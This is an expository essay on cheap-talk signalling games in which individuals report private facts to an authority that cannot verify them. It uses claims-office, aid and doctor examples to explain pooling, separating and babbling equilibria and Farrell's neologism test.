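# Signalling equilibria when individuals report on themselves to an authority that cannot check

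## The reporting game and its three kinds of equilibrium

A signalling game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One of its two players knows a fact that the other doesn't, and sends a message about it. The other player sees only the message, then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists began using such models in the 1970s to explain how able workers show employers their ability.

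When people report on themselves to an authority, the message is often just words. A patient tells a doctor how bad the pain is, a benefits applicant says she lives alone, and a traveller says he has had no fever. Economists call this cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages".

Farrell and Rabin argue that words can carry information even when uttering them changes nobody's payoff, because the listener reacts to them and the reaction can matter a great deal to the speaker. A patient who exaggerates, for example, may end up with the wrong drug. What an authority can learn from such reports therefore depends on what the individuals want it to do. According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that talk works differently between people with common interests than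 between people with opposed ones. The cases in between prompted Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel to write their 1982 paper, one of the first formal analyses of messages that don't directly affect payoffs.

### A claims office

In a simple example, an office hands out a grant, and 30 percent of claimants meet the conditions. Each claimant knows whether they do, but the office has no way to find out, since it sees no documents, makes no home visits and does no audits afterwards. Its form has a single question with two boxes, "entitled" and "not entitled". The office looks at which box the claimant ticked and then awards or refuses the grant.

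The private fact is the claimant's *type*, written t. The ticked box is the *report*, m, and the grant or refusal is the *response*, a. Before reading a form, the office assigns each claimant a 0.3 probability of being entitled. The claimants also know this *prior*, p(t). After reading the form, the office updates the prior to a *posterior*, μ(t|m), its probability that the claimant is of type t given report m.

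The office grants a claim only if its posterior probability μ that the claimant is entitled is at least 0.6. Such a threshold depends on the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. For example, if a wrongful grant causes a loss of 3 and a wrongful refusal causes a loss of 2, granting has an expected loss of 3(1 − μ) and refusing has an expected loss of 2μ. Granting is at least as good when 3(1 − μ) ≤ 2μ, or μ ≥ 0.6. If the office didn't read the forms, its belief would stay at 0.3 and it would refuse everybody.

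A *strategy* is a complete plan of how a player will act. The individual's strategy is σ(m|t), the probability that someone of type t sends report m. If half of the non-entitled tick "entitled", σ is 0.5 for that report and type. It makes no difference to the authority whether each of them tosses a coin or half of them always lie. The authority's strategy is α(a|m), the probability that it gives response a to report m.

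### What the office should believe

Suppose the office knows how claimants of each type fill in the form. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior:

μ(t|m) = σ(m|t) p(t) / Σ σ(m|t′) p(t′), with the sum running over all types t′.

The numerator is the share of all claimants who are of type t and send report m, and the denominator is the share who send report m. As an example, suppose that 300 of a thousand claimants are entitled and always tick "entitled", while the share of liars among the other 700 varies.

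If none of the 700 lie, the office gets 300 forms marked "entitled", all true, and its posterior is 1. If all of them lie, it gets 1,000 such forms, of which 300 are true, and its posterior is 0.3, the same as its prior. If half of them lie, it gets 300 + 350 = 650 such forms, and its posterior is 300/650, or about 0.46.

| Non-entitled who tick "entitled" | Share of all forms marked "entitled" | Posterior after "entitled" | Posterior after "not entitled" | Average posterior |
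|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30 |
| half | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.65 × 0.46 + 0.35 × 0 ≈ 0.30 |
| all | 1.00 | 0.30 | no such forms | 1.00 × 0.30 = 0.30 |

When half of the non-entitled claimants lie, a report of "entitled" raises the probability that the claimant is entitled from 0.30 to 0.46. That is still below the 0.6 threshold, so the office refuses these claimants as well as those who tick "not entitled". Its expected cost is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 per claimant, the same as it would be without the form. A report can therefore carry information and still be useless to the authority, because it never changes a decision. Game theorists reserve the term *influential* for equilibria in which the response depends on the report.

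The last column shows a general property: the average of the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is always the prior. To prove this, let P(m) be the share of claimants who send report m, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. Multiplying both sides of the rule by P(m) gives P(m) μ(t|m) = σ(m|t) p(t). Summing over all reports leaves p(t) on the right, because each type always sends some report and so its σ's sum to 1. In the terms of *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, beliefs are a martingale, meaning that your expected future belief equals your current one. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out in *Bayesian Persuasion* that Bayes' rule puts no other restriction on the distribution of posteriors.

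This means that no way of reporting, honest or dishonest, can raise the claims office's average belief that claimants are entitled. If a report of "entitled" raises its belief, a report of "not entitled" has to lower it. Honest reporting only spreads the beliefs out, towards 0 for some claimants and 1 for others.

The property depends on the office knowing how much lying goes on, which a real office might not. Suppose half of the non-entitled lie and the office assumes that none do. It then holds a belief of 1 about each of the 650 people in every thousand who claim to be entitled, so its average belief is 0.65, more than twice the truth. The theory rules out this error by requiring, as part of equilibrium, that the authority's beliefs fit what individuals actually do.

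### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

Let u(t, a) be the payoff to an individual of type t when the authority responds with a, and let v(t, a) be the authority's payoff. Neither payoff depends on the report m, which makes this a game of cheap talk. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in their handbook survey *Signalling*, use this property to distinguish the costless case from signalling games in general.

A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* consists of a strategy σ for the individual, a strategy α for the authority and a belief μ for every possible report, which together meet three conditions.

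1. Individuals send only reports that serve them best, given how the authority responds. For every type t, σ(m|t) > 0 only if m maximises Σ α(a|m) u(t, a), summed over responses.
2. The authority gives only responses that serve it best, given what it believes after the report. For every report m, α(a|m) > 0 only if a maximises Σ μ(t|m) v(t, a), summed over types.
3. Beliefs come from Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies, that is, for every report that some type sends with positive probability.

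Each row in the table describes a pattern of reporting, and the arithmetic covers only the third condition, so correct posteriors alone do not make a row an equilibrium. A pattern can last only if no claimant would do better by ticking the other box, which depends on what claimants want. The authority's condition also assumes that the office decides after reading the form and cannot commit beforehand to a rule it would later prefer to break.

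The third condition does not restrict what the office believes about a person who ticks a box that no claimant ever ticks. When every claimant ticks "entitled", no one ticks the other box, so the rule for that box gives zero divided by zero. The office may then believe anything about a person who does tick it: that she is surely entitled, that she surely is not, or that the probability she is entitled is still 0.3.

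The authority is less free in its response than in its belief, because its response to every report, including those nobody sends, must be the best one for some belief. Kreps and Sobel give the example of a receiver who threatens to blow up the world on hearing a certain message. A plain Nash equilibrium requires only that each strategy be a best reply to the other, so it can include this threat if the message is never sent and the receiver never has to act on it. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules the threat out because blowing up the world is not the receiver's best response under any belief.

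Pessimistic beliefs survive, however, and they can deter individuals from switching reports much as a threat would. According to Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, this is why signalling games often have many equilibria. Theorists have proposed tests for telling reasonable beliefs from contrived ones. Kreps and Sobel mention an unremarkable option that the authority always has when reports are free to send. It can interpret an unsent report exactly as it interprets one that individuals do send, so nobody gains by switching to the unsent report.

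### Separating, pooling and partial pooling

Game theorists sort these equilibria by how much the authority learns.

In a *separating equilibrium*, the authority learns the individual's type, because no two types ever send the same report. After any report, the posterior is 1 for the true type and 0 for the rest. A type may use several reports, as long as no other type uses any of them. The first row of the table has this pattern.

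In a *pooling equilibrium* the authority learns nothing, so its posterior after every report it receives equals the prior. Kreps and Sobel define pooling slightly more narrowly, as all types sending the same report, which is the pattern in the last row. But if every claimant, entitled or not, tossed a coin to choose a box, both boxes would be used and the office's posterior would still be 0.3 after either one. That also counts as pooling here, because the concern is what the authority learns.

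Everything between these extremes is *partial pooling*, or "semi-separating" in much of the literature. Reports change the authority's beliefs but leave some cases uncertain. This can happen because some individuals randomise, or because different individuals of one type behave differently, as in the middle row. It can also happen without randomness or false statements. Suppose the entitled 30 percent consists of 20 percent who qualify for a small grant and 10 percent who qualify for a large one, and both groups tick "entitled" while the other 70 percent tick "not entitled". The office then knows for certain who is entitled to a grant, but only that each of them is twice as likely to qualify for the small one as for the large one. Kreps and Sobel list further varieties, such as several separate pools, or types who randomise between a report that reveals their type and one that other types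 also send.

Wolitzky uses a parallel set of names for cheap talk: fully revealing for separating, babbling for pooling, and partially revealing for what lies between.

### Costly signals and provable facts

In the best-known signalling model, Michael Spence's model of education, the signal works because it costs some people more than others. *Signalling* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives a numerical version. Half of all workers produce 2 and the other half produce 5.5, and employers cannot tell them apart when they hire. A unit of schooling does not raise a worker's output, but it costs him 8 divided by that output, which is 4 for the less able and about 1.45 for the able. If employers pay 5.5 to workers with schooling and 2 to workers without, the less able would net only 1.5 by enrolling, so they take the 2. The able net about 4.05 by enrolling, so they enrol, and employers can infer a worker's ability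 from his schooling.

Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, states the general condition. If the two groups produce f₁ and f₂, with f₂ the larger, and a unit of schooling costs them c₁ and c₂, then an amount e\* separates them when

(f₂ − f₁)/c₁ < e\* < (f₂ − f₁)/c₂.

Below the lower limit the less able would enrol too. Above the upper one the able would not bother. In Rasmusen's example the limits are 0.875 and about 2.41, and one unit falls between them. But if schooling costs both groups the same, the two limits coincide and no amount will do. A tick on a claims form is in that position, since either box costs either type nothing. If two types of claimant each strictly prefer a different report, it can only be because they want different responses from the office. (A conscience, or a fear of being found out, would put a price on false ticks and bring back some of Spence's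 logic.)

The game changes when individuals can prove facts about themselves. Suppose the office asks for a certificate that every entitled claimant has and nobody can forge. Claimants who are not entitled can then no longer send the same report as those who are. In models of this kind, which go back to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, individuals can withhold information but cannot make false claims, so the reports available to them depend on the truth. If every entitled claimant wants the grant and can attach the certificate, the office can infer that anyone who leaves it out is not entitled. The office cannot draw this inference with cheap talk, because every type can send every report.

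### False words and false beliefs

In equilibrium, a tick that costs nothing and proves nothing gets its meaning from who sends it. Farrell and Rabin show this with a firm that wants to put a worker, Sally, into a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Sally wants the job that suits her. In one equilibrium, she reports her ability truthfully and the firm places her accordingly. In another, she says "my ability is low" when it is high and "my ability is high" when it is low, and the firm takes each sentence to mean the opposite. She gets the right job either way, and would also get it if she said "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided the firm interpreted the words that way.

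Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, proves that swapping the labels on the reports one for one in any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game produces another equilibrium. Individuals send the new label wherever they sent the old one, and the authority responds to it as it did to the old one. Every type can still get the same responses, so none has a reason to change its behaviour. The authority's posteriors are also the same, so it has no reason to change its behaviour either. Wolitzky takes a similar argument further and replaces each report with the response it brings about, so that "I am entitled" is treated as a request for the grant.

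Sobel therefore separates lying from deception. A lie is a statement whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false. Deception means leaving the listener with a belief further from the truth than another available message would have. In the earlier example where half of the non-entitled tick "entitled", each of them tells a lie that deceives, because the office puts the chance of entitlement at 0.46 when the honest box would have brought it down to 0. If all 700 lie, the office puts the chance at 0.3 after reading "entitled", the same as before. If it would also put the chance at 0.3 after reading "not entitled", none of the 700 lies deceives, because an honest tick would have brought the office no nearer to the truth.

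This freedom over labels is an odd description of real people, as Farrell and Rabin agree. Listeners who share a language with the speaker start from the ordinary meaning of the words, without wondering whether "low" might mean "high", and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. For a theory of self-reports, assuming ordinary meanings is mostly a convenience. Swapping labels does not change who gets what, so we can let "entitled" carry its usual meaning and concentrate on who has a reason to tick it.

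## Pooling: when free reports tell the authority nothing

In the claims office, all claimants have a reason to tick "entitled", because they want the grant whether or not they meet the conditions. Economists call this *transparent motives*, meaning that every type ranks the authority's responses in the same way, so the authority knows in advance what the individual wants.

Farrell and Rabin change their story about Sally and the firm to show the trouble this causes. The demanding job now pays better and the firm can't easily monitor how she performs, so she wants that job whatever her ability. The firm still wants to match the job to her ability. It gains 3 from a match in the undemanding job and 1 from a match in the demanding one. It thinks high and low ability are equally likely, so without more information it gives her the undemanding job. Sally would say "my ability is high" whether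 or not it was true, so the firm learns nothing from hearing it.

### Why no report can help

Four assumptions lead to this result. Reports are free, so a claimant compares the two boxes only by what the office will do after each. Every type wants the grant, so every claimant prefers the box that makes a grant more likely. The office cannot check, so a liar has the same chance of a grant as an honest claimant who ticks the same box. The office decides after reading the form, and it chooses the best action given its beliefs at that point.

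Let g(m) be the probability that the office grants a claim after report m. If g were higher for "entitled" than for "not entitled", all claimants would tick "entitled". If it were lower, they would all tick "not entitled". So claimants use both boxes only if g is the same for both. Whether they use one box or both, entitled and non-entitled claimants therefore have the same chance of a grant. This holds even if the grant is worth far more to some claimants than to others, since all of them prefer a higher chance of getting it.

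The office's incentives then determine g. With the original prior of 0.3, a g above zero would mean that the office sometimes grants the claim after every report in use, so its posterior after each of them would have to be at least 0.6. But the posteriors must average 0.3, so g is zero and the office refuses everybody. If 70 percent of claimants were entitled, a g below 1 would require a posterior of at most 0.6 after every report in use. Such posteriors can't average 0.7, so the office would grant every claim. The value of g is undetermined only when the prior is exactly 0.6, because the office is then indifferent between granting and refusing.

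A longer form would not help, because even with a hundred boxes or a blank page for their own words, claimants would all choose whatever brought the best chance of a grant. Kamada and Siththaranjan (2025), in *When Can Communication Be Informative?*, prove the result for any finite number of types and reports, even if both sides can randomise, as long as the authority has only two responses. Similarly, in the model of conflict in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), free messages cannot influence what the receiver does, because every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate more. With three or more responses, the reports individuals use must still be worth the same to them, but these reports can lead to different responses if the authority randomises, as *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) explains.

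The proof is about the office's decisions, not its beliefs. When 30 percent of claimants are entitled, the office refuses everybody as long as its posterior after "entitled" does not exceed 0.6. That requires at least 200 of the 700 non-entitled claimants in every thousand to tick "entitled". The other 500 could answer honestly, since they would be refused whichever box they ticked. The office would then learn something from the reports but would still refuse everybody.

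### Who loses

When the office refuses everybody, the 300 entitled claimants in every thousand lose out. The office also loses 0.6 per claimant from these wrongful refusals. A perfect check would reveal every claimant's type and prevent all mistakes, so it would be worth 0.6 per claimant to the office.

The non-entitled gain nothing from this, because the office would also refuse them if it knew the truth. Honest reporting would therefore help the office and the entitled without hurting anybody. Koessler (2008), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gives a numerical game with the same feature. If the authority learned the truth, it would gain, one type would get 5 instead of 1, and the other would still get 1. Yet the only equilibrium reveals nothing. Honest reporting could not last, because once the office believed the forms, each non-entitled claimant could get a grant by ticking the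 other box.

When 70 percent of claimants are entitled and the office grants every claim, the entitled lose nothing and the non-entitled gain a grant. The office bears the whole loss. It makes 300 wrongful grants per thousand claimants and loses 3 on each, or 0.9 per claimant.

If a share p of claimants are entitled, the office would pay up to the smaller of 2p and 3(1 − p) per claimant to learn which ones are.

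| Share entitled | What the office does | Whom it treats wrongly | Most it would pay per claimant for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | refuses all | the entitled | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | refuses all | the entitled | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | either | the entitled or the non-entitled | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | grants all | the non-entitled | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | grants all | the non-entitled | 0.3 |

The truth is worth most when the prior is at the office's threshold and least when nearly all claimants are of one type. The table also shows how much an entitled claimant's outcome depends on who else applies. If the entitled share rises from 59 to 61 percent, the office switches from refusing everyone to granting every claim, even if no individual's circumstances have changed.

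### Babbling

In the claims office, transparent motives mean that the only possible outcome is one where the office learns nothing from the form. But every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which the authority ignores the reports, even if both sides want exactly the same thing. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

Let a₀ be the authority's best response to its prior, and suppose it gives a₀ after every report. Let all types choose their reports with the same probabilities σ(m), for example by tossing the same coin. This meets all three conditions for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium:

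1. Every report costs nothing and brings a₀, so no individual can do better by sending a different one.
2. The authority's belief is always its prior, as the next condition confirms, so a₀ is its best response to every report.
3. Bayes' rule gives μ(t|m) = σ(m) p(t) / Σ σ(m) p(t′). The σ(m) cancels and the priors sum to 1, which leaves p(t). After a report that nobody sends, the authority may believe anything, so let it keep its prior there too.

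The proof doesn't use the individual's preferences, so it works for any cheap-talk game of this kind. It does require a best response to the prior to exist, and one always does if the authority chooses from a finite list. Farrell and Rabin mention an apparent exception from *Cheap talk games may have unique, informative equilibrium outcomes* (Seidmann 1992). Seidmann's game has no equilibrium of the usual kind without talk, and its only equilibrium with talk is informative. That cannot happen in the claims office, where the game without talk is a single decision by the office.

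Farrell and Rabin call babbling absurd in their original example, where Sally wants the job that suits her. The firm would be ignoring her plain English even though she has no reason to lie. Babbling survives there only because each side expects it of the other, and the firm could end it by acting on what Sally says. The claims office can't do the same, because people who aren't entitled would lie if it acted on their claims.

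When claimants babble, a thousand of them can submit identical forms or, if they toss coins, split into two piles of about 500. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, point out that any equilibrium with unused reports has a counterpart with the same outcomes in which individuals use all of them. For example, a tenth of each type could switch from the popular box to the empty one, and the office could treat both boxes alike. Theorists therefore seldom distinguish between the two cases. An inspector, however, might mistake the variety of answers for a sign that the form was working. To find out, the inspector would have to compare the share of entitled claimants in the two piles, which requires the kind of check that the office cannot make.

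### When claimants want different things

Reports can convey information if some types want a different response, but that difference alone is not enough. Kamada and Siththaranjan show that, with two responses, there must be one type for whom both the claimant and the office prefer a grant, and another for whom both prefer a refusal. Suppose instead that the entitled are too proud to accept a grant and only the non-entitled want one. The two types would willingly tick different boxes, but any box that brought a grant would attract only non-entitled claimants, so the office would refuse them.

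### When the authority knows something too

An authority's private information can improve its decisions without making the reports more informative. Suppose the office has a record on each claimant that is right nine times in ten, and claimants can't see it. If 30 percent of claimants are entitled, the office grants claims where the record is favourable and refuses the rest. Per thousand claimants, it makes 70 wrongful grants and 30 wrongful refusals, and its loss falls from 0.6 to 0.27 per claimant.

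The form still doesn't affect the office's decision. If one box raised the office's belief more than the other, the office would be at least as willing to grant after that box, whatever the record showed. Both types would then tick that box, unless the choice made no difference to the decision.

Reports become useful when the authority's private knowledge affects which report is best for the person making it. The following story uses numbers from an example by Koessler. A relief fund has money for one of two villages, north or south, and hasn't said which. Both are equally likely, and two-thirds of the claimants live in the chosen village. The fund wants to pay only the people from that village, but every claimant wants the money.

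Suppose the fund believes what claimants say about where they live. A claimant from the north knows that most claimants come from the village with the money, so she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that it is the north. She therefore has a two-thirds chance of being paid if she tells the truth, and a one-third chance if she says she lives in the south. So she tells the truth, and so does a claimant from the south. All the claimants want the same response, but they don't know which report will bring it, and where they live gives them some evidence about that.

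Exceptions to the impossibility result go back at least to Daniel Seidmann's *Effective cheap talk with conflicting interests* (1990). In *Communication in Cournot oligopoly* (2014), Goltsman and Pavlov study two competing firms that announce their production costs before deciding how much to produce. Each firm wants its rival to produce less, whatever its own costs are. Goltsman and Pavlov prove that one round of announcements conveys nothing if several conditions hold, including that the firms' costs are independent of each other. They also give examples in which announcements convey information when a condition fails. The independence condition also fails in the relief fund, where the fund's secret is correlated with the claimant's home.

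When individuals want only somewhat more than the authority would give them, its private information can make their reports more or less informative. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) says that in most such models it makes them less informative. *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2012) gives a case where it makes them more informative. The authority receives a signal that is either exactly right or pure noise, and it can't tell which. If a report agrees with the signal, the authority trusts the signal more and moves its response towards the truth. If they disagree, it discards the signal and follows the report alone, so an individual who exaggerates may get more than she wanted. In one example, babbling is the only equilibrium without the signal, but reports convey some information with it. That risk of getting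 too much wouldn't deter a claimant who wants a grant, since she cannot have too large a grant.

### When some people always tell the truth

Farrell and Rabin suspect that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie. How much such people help the authority depends on the prior.

Suppose 30 percent of claimants are entitled, half of each type always tell the truth, and the rest tick whichever box benefits them. If the non-entitled claimants in the second group all tick "entitled", the posterior probability that someone who ticks it is entitled is 0.46, and the office still refuses everybody. If 80 percent of each type always tell the truth, only 140 non-entitled claimants in a thousand lie. The posterior rises to 300/440, or 0.68, and the office grants these claims. Its loss falls from 0.6 to 0.42 per claimant. With this prior, the forms can change the office's decisions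 only if at least five claimants in seven always tell the truth.

With 70 percent entitled, a much smaller honest group is enough. If a tenth of claimants always tell the truth and everybody else ticks "entitled", 30 people in a thousand tick "not entitled". The office knows that none of them qualify and refuses them, which cuts its loss from 0.9 to 0.81. It grants everyone else's claim, including those of the 270 non-entitled claimants who lie.

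### When the authority believes what it reads

An office that believes every form learns no more than a sceptical one, but it acts on the forms anyway. If all claimants act in their own interest, they all tick "entitled" and all get the grant. When 70 percent are entitled, believing the forms makes no difference, because a sceptical office would also grant every claim. When 30 percent are entitled, the office makes 700 wrongful grants per thousand claimants and loses 2.1 per claimant, three and a half times what it would lose by ignoring the forms.

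Claimants who always tell the truth reduce the credulous office's losses. If 80 percent of claimants do so, the credulous office makes the same decisions as the sceptical one and loses the same 0.42 per claimant. If only half do, it loses 1.05 per claimant, still well above the 0.6 it would lose by refusing everybody.

Even a few clerks who believe the forms can make them uninformative for the rest of the office. Suppose one clerk in twenty believes the forms, the other nineteen refuse everyone, and claimants don't know which clerk they will get. Ticking "entitled" now gives a non-entitled claimant a 5 percent chance of a grant, while ticking the honest box gives none. The 500 non-entitled claimants who had nothing to lose by being honest when the tick made no difference now have a reason to lie.

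## Separating: when a free report is believed

Claimants lie to the office because everyone wants the response meant for the entitled. Free reports can be more credible when a false one would get the individual a response she doesn't want.

### The condition for truth

Let a(t) be the authority's best response when it knows that the individual is of type t, and suppose that each type has only one such response. A separating equilibrium exists exactly when every type t likes its own response at least as much as the response meant for any other type t′:

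u(t, a(t)) ≥ u(t, a(t′)).

The condition is necessary because in a separating equilibrium every report reveals its sender's type, so type t gets a(t). She could also get a(t′) by sending the report of type t′, and the choice of report does not itself affect her payoff. If she preferred a(t′), she would send that report, and it would no longer reveal its sender's type.

This condition is also sufficient. When it holds, there is an equilibrium in which every type names itself and the authority believes the report. The authority's beliefs are correct, and no type gains by naming another. The authority can treat any unexpected response, such as a blank form, as if it were one of the reports it expects. Farrell and Rabin point out that the same requirement appears in mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for collecting private information, where it is called incentive compatibility.

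The condition does not depend on the prior, although the prior determined every decision in the claims office. When reports separate the types, the authority becomes certain of each individual's type whatever it believed beforehand, so the mix of types does not affect whether honest reporting can last.

### Two levels of need

Suppose an authority can give any amount of aid, a, to an individual whose need, t, is either 0 or 1. It wants aid to match need, so its payoff is −(a − t)². If it thinks the need is 1 with probability μ, its expected loss is μ(1 − a)² + (1 − μ)a², which is smallest at a = μ. It therefore gives aid equal to the expected need.

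The individual wants a to equal t + b, where b is zero or positive, so her payoff is −(a − t − b)². Both sides know b, which is called her *bias*.

If reports reveal need, individuals with need 1 get 1 and those with need 0 get nothing. Someone with need 1 wants 1 + b. Honesty leaves her b short, while claiming need 0 would leave her 1 + b short, so she is honest. Someone with need 0 wants b. Honesty gives her a loss of b², and overclaiming gives her a loss of (1 − b)², because she gets 1 − b more than she wants. She is honest if

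b² ≤ (1 − b)², which simplifies to b ≤ 1/2.

Truth is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the bias is at most 1/2, half the distance between the two needs. If the needs were d apart, the limit would be d/2, so a more detailed question can be harder to answer honestly. With b = 0.4 and possible needs of 0, 0.5 and 1, someone with need 0 would claim 0.5, because 0.1 too much is better than 0.4 too little. (If need can take any value between 0 and 1, no positive bias is small enough for full honesty.)

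A patient with headaches may be in a similar position. The doctor can't see a headache, so she has to choose a treatment based on the patient's description. Suppose she recommends ordinary painkillers for occasional headaches and a daily drug with unpleasant side effects for frequent, disabling ones. A patient with occasional headaches might like something a little stronger than the doctor would suggest. But if he describes disabling headaches, he will get the daily drug, which is much stronger than he wants, so he tells the truth. A patient who wants the strongest drug for its own sake has no such reason to be honest, so the doctor, like the claims office, can't rely on his report.

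### Truthful, revealing and believed

A report is truthful if its ordinary meaning is correct. It reveals the sender's type if no other type sends it. The authority believes a report if it responds as though the report's ordinary meaning were correct. These three properties often occur together, but they don't have to.

When all claimants tick "entitled", those who are entitled tell the truth, but their reports reveal nothing and are not believed. The credulous office believes the same tick even from people who are lying. Under a reversed code like Sally's, every report is false but still reveals the claimant's type. A report can also be true and believed but useless, such as "my need is either 0 or 1".

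The condition for a report to reveal the type, b ≤ 1/2, is the same under the ordinary code and the reversed one. Even when it holds, the authority may ignore the report, because babbling is still an equilibrium.

### Separation or babbling?

Suppose 30 percent of individuals have need 1 and b = 0.4. Under babbling, everyone gets the expected need, 0.3. The losses are as follows.

| | Aid she wants | Aid and loss under babbling | Aid and loss under separation |
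|---|---|---|---|
| Individual with need 0 | 0.4 | 0.3, loss 0.01 | 0, loss 0.16 |
| Individual with need 1 | 1.4 | 0.3, loss 1.21 | 1, loss 0.16 |
| Authority, on average | | loss 0.21 | loss 0 |

The authority prefers separation, and so would individuals who don't yet know their own need, since their average loss would be 0.16 rather than the 0.37 they would face under babbling. But individuals with need 0 do better under babbling, which gives them nearly what they want. So it isn't enough to say that both sides would agree to communicate.

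Game theorists usually choose between equilibria by asking what the authority should infer from a report it didn't expect. The best-known test is the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps published in 1987. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, sets it out in two steps. The first removes every type that would lose by sending the unexpected report even if the authority gave its most favourable response. The second rejects the equilibrium if some remaining type would gain by sending the report even if the authority, considering only the remaining types, gave its least favourable response.

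The test can rule out equilibria when signals are costly. In Zeng's version of Spence's model, less able workers produce 1 and pay 1 per unit of schooling, while able workers produce 2 and pay 0.5. Suppose both kinds are equally common, nobody goes to school, and employers pay everyone 1.5. If a worker then gets 0.75 units of schooling, employers should conclude that this worker is able, because a less able worker would net only 1.25 even at a wage of 2, less than the 1.5 available without schooling. Employers would therefore pay 2, and an able worker would net 1.625 by enrolling, so the equilibrium without schooling fails.

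With free reports, the first step never removes anybody, because the authority might respond to an unexpected report exactly as it responds to the individual's usual one, and she would then lose nothing by sending it. The second step must therefore allow for every possible belief. One of those beliefs leads to her usual response, so she can't be sure of a gain, and every equilibrium passes, including babbling.

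A stricter test, D1, fails for a similar reason. Under D1, the authority rules out type t if another type t′ would strictly gain from every response that leaves t no worse off. But one such response is the one t already gets, and t′ can't strictly gain from it, since otherwise t′ would already be copying t's report. *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) gives a more general reason why tests of this kind have no effect. Every equilibrium has an equivalent in which individuals use all the reports, so no report is unexpected.

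### Saying something new

These tests don't depend on what the words mean. Farrell and Rabin assume that listeners start from the ordinary meaning. They call a type *self-signalling* if the individual wants the authority to think she is that type when she is, and not otherwise. In the two-need game, someone with need 1 always wants the authority to know it. Someone with need 0 would rather be taken for need 0 than need 1 if b is at most 1/2. In that case both types are self-signalling, and Farrell and Rabin would expect the authority to believe either report.

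With only two types, this is the same inequality as the condition for truth. It shows that honesty could last if the authority listened. Farrell and Rabin add that people who share a language can always make themselves understood, so an authority would have no good reason to ignore them.

Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, turns this idea into a test of a whole equilibrium. A *neologism* is a report that nobody sends in the equilibrium but whose literal meaning is clear, namely "my type is in the set K". If the authority believes it, it gives the best response to its prior restricted to K. The neologism is credible if

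1. every type in K would strictly gain from having it believed, compared with what that type gets in the equilibrium, and
2. no type outside K would gain.

An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no credible neologism exists.

In the example with b = 0.4, suppose that everybody babbles by leaving the form blank and gets 0.3. If someone instead writes "my need is 1" and the authority believes her, it gives her 1. This cuts the loss of an individual with need 1 from 1.21 to 0.16. It would raise the loss of an individual with need 0 from 0.01 to 0.36, so she leaves her form blank. Babbling therefore fails the test, because only individuals with need 1 want to write the sentence.

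The separating equilibrium passes this test. New ways of saying "my need is 1" or "my need is 0" would bring the same aid as the old ones, so nobody strictly gains from them. The remaining new message is "I won't say", which covers both types and would bring aid of 0.3 if the authority treated it as uninformative. Individuals with need 0 would gain from that and those with need 1 would lose, so an authority that reasons this through will conclude that anyone who refuses to say has need 0.

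The test sometimes favours less information. Farrell and Rabin describe a game in which Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If the firm knew too, it would hire her for that task and she would get 2. If she misled it, she would get 1. If it can't tell, it makes her a well-paid manager and she gets 3. Honesty satisfies the incentive condition, since 2 is more than 1. But whichever task is worth doing, Sally would rather say "I won't tell you", so that statement is credible and the separating equilibrium fails. Farrell and Rabin conclude that people will not always share as much information as their incentives would allow.

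Lai and Lim tested this reasoning in the laboratory, with two equally likely types of sender. In both of their main games, a sender earned 20 if the receiver learned her type and responded accordingly. The games differed in what she earned if the receiver learned nothing.

| | Type s earns if the receiver learns nothing | Type t earns if the receiver learns nothing | Is "I won't tell you my type" credible? |
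|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 30 | 30 | yes, because both types gain |
| Game 2 | 50 | 10 | no, because only type s gains |

Senders gain 10 on average from keeping the receiver ignorant in both games, so average earnings can't explain a difference in behaviour. Some groups could say only "my type is s" or "my type is t", while others could also say "I won't tell you my type".

Truthful equilibria that passed Farrell's test occurred more often than those that failed it. Senders departed from honesty as the test predicts, and receivers seemed to understand why. In Game 1, full revelation was more common when senders could not refuse, although both types would have earned more if the receiver had ignored them. This suggests that an authority can learn less by offering a "prefer not to say" box if every type would like to tick it.

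In other sessions, Lai and Lim replaced the sentences with meaningless symbols and introduced a third symbol after 20 of the 40 rounds. Behaviour varied more between groups. Among groups that had learned to reveal types with the first two symbols, the third symbol disrupted this code less often in Game 2 than in Game 1. Farrell's test does not always make a clear prediction, but the experiment supports it where it does.

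### When the test rejects everything

Suppose the bias b is 0.6, so an individual with need 0 wants 0.6. Under babbling she gets 0.3 too little, and if the authority believed her need was 1 she would get 0.4 too much. She therefore leaves the form blank, which makes "my need is 1" credible, so babbling fails the test. But separation is not an equilibrium when b is above 1/2. Once the people with need 1 have identified themselves, the authority infers that anyone who leaves the form blank has need 0, and gives them nothing. Getting 0.6 too little is worse for them than getting 0.4 too much, so they write "my need is 1" as well.

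With 30 percent of individuals at need 1, the test gives three different verdicts.

| Bias b | Is truth an equilibrium? | Does "my need is 1" break babbling? | What passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | yes | yes | separation |
| above 0.5, up to 0.65 | no | yes | nothing |
| above 0.65 | no | no | babbling |

The second limit is 0.65 because that is halfway between 0.3, the aid under babbling, and 1.

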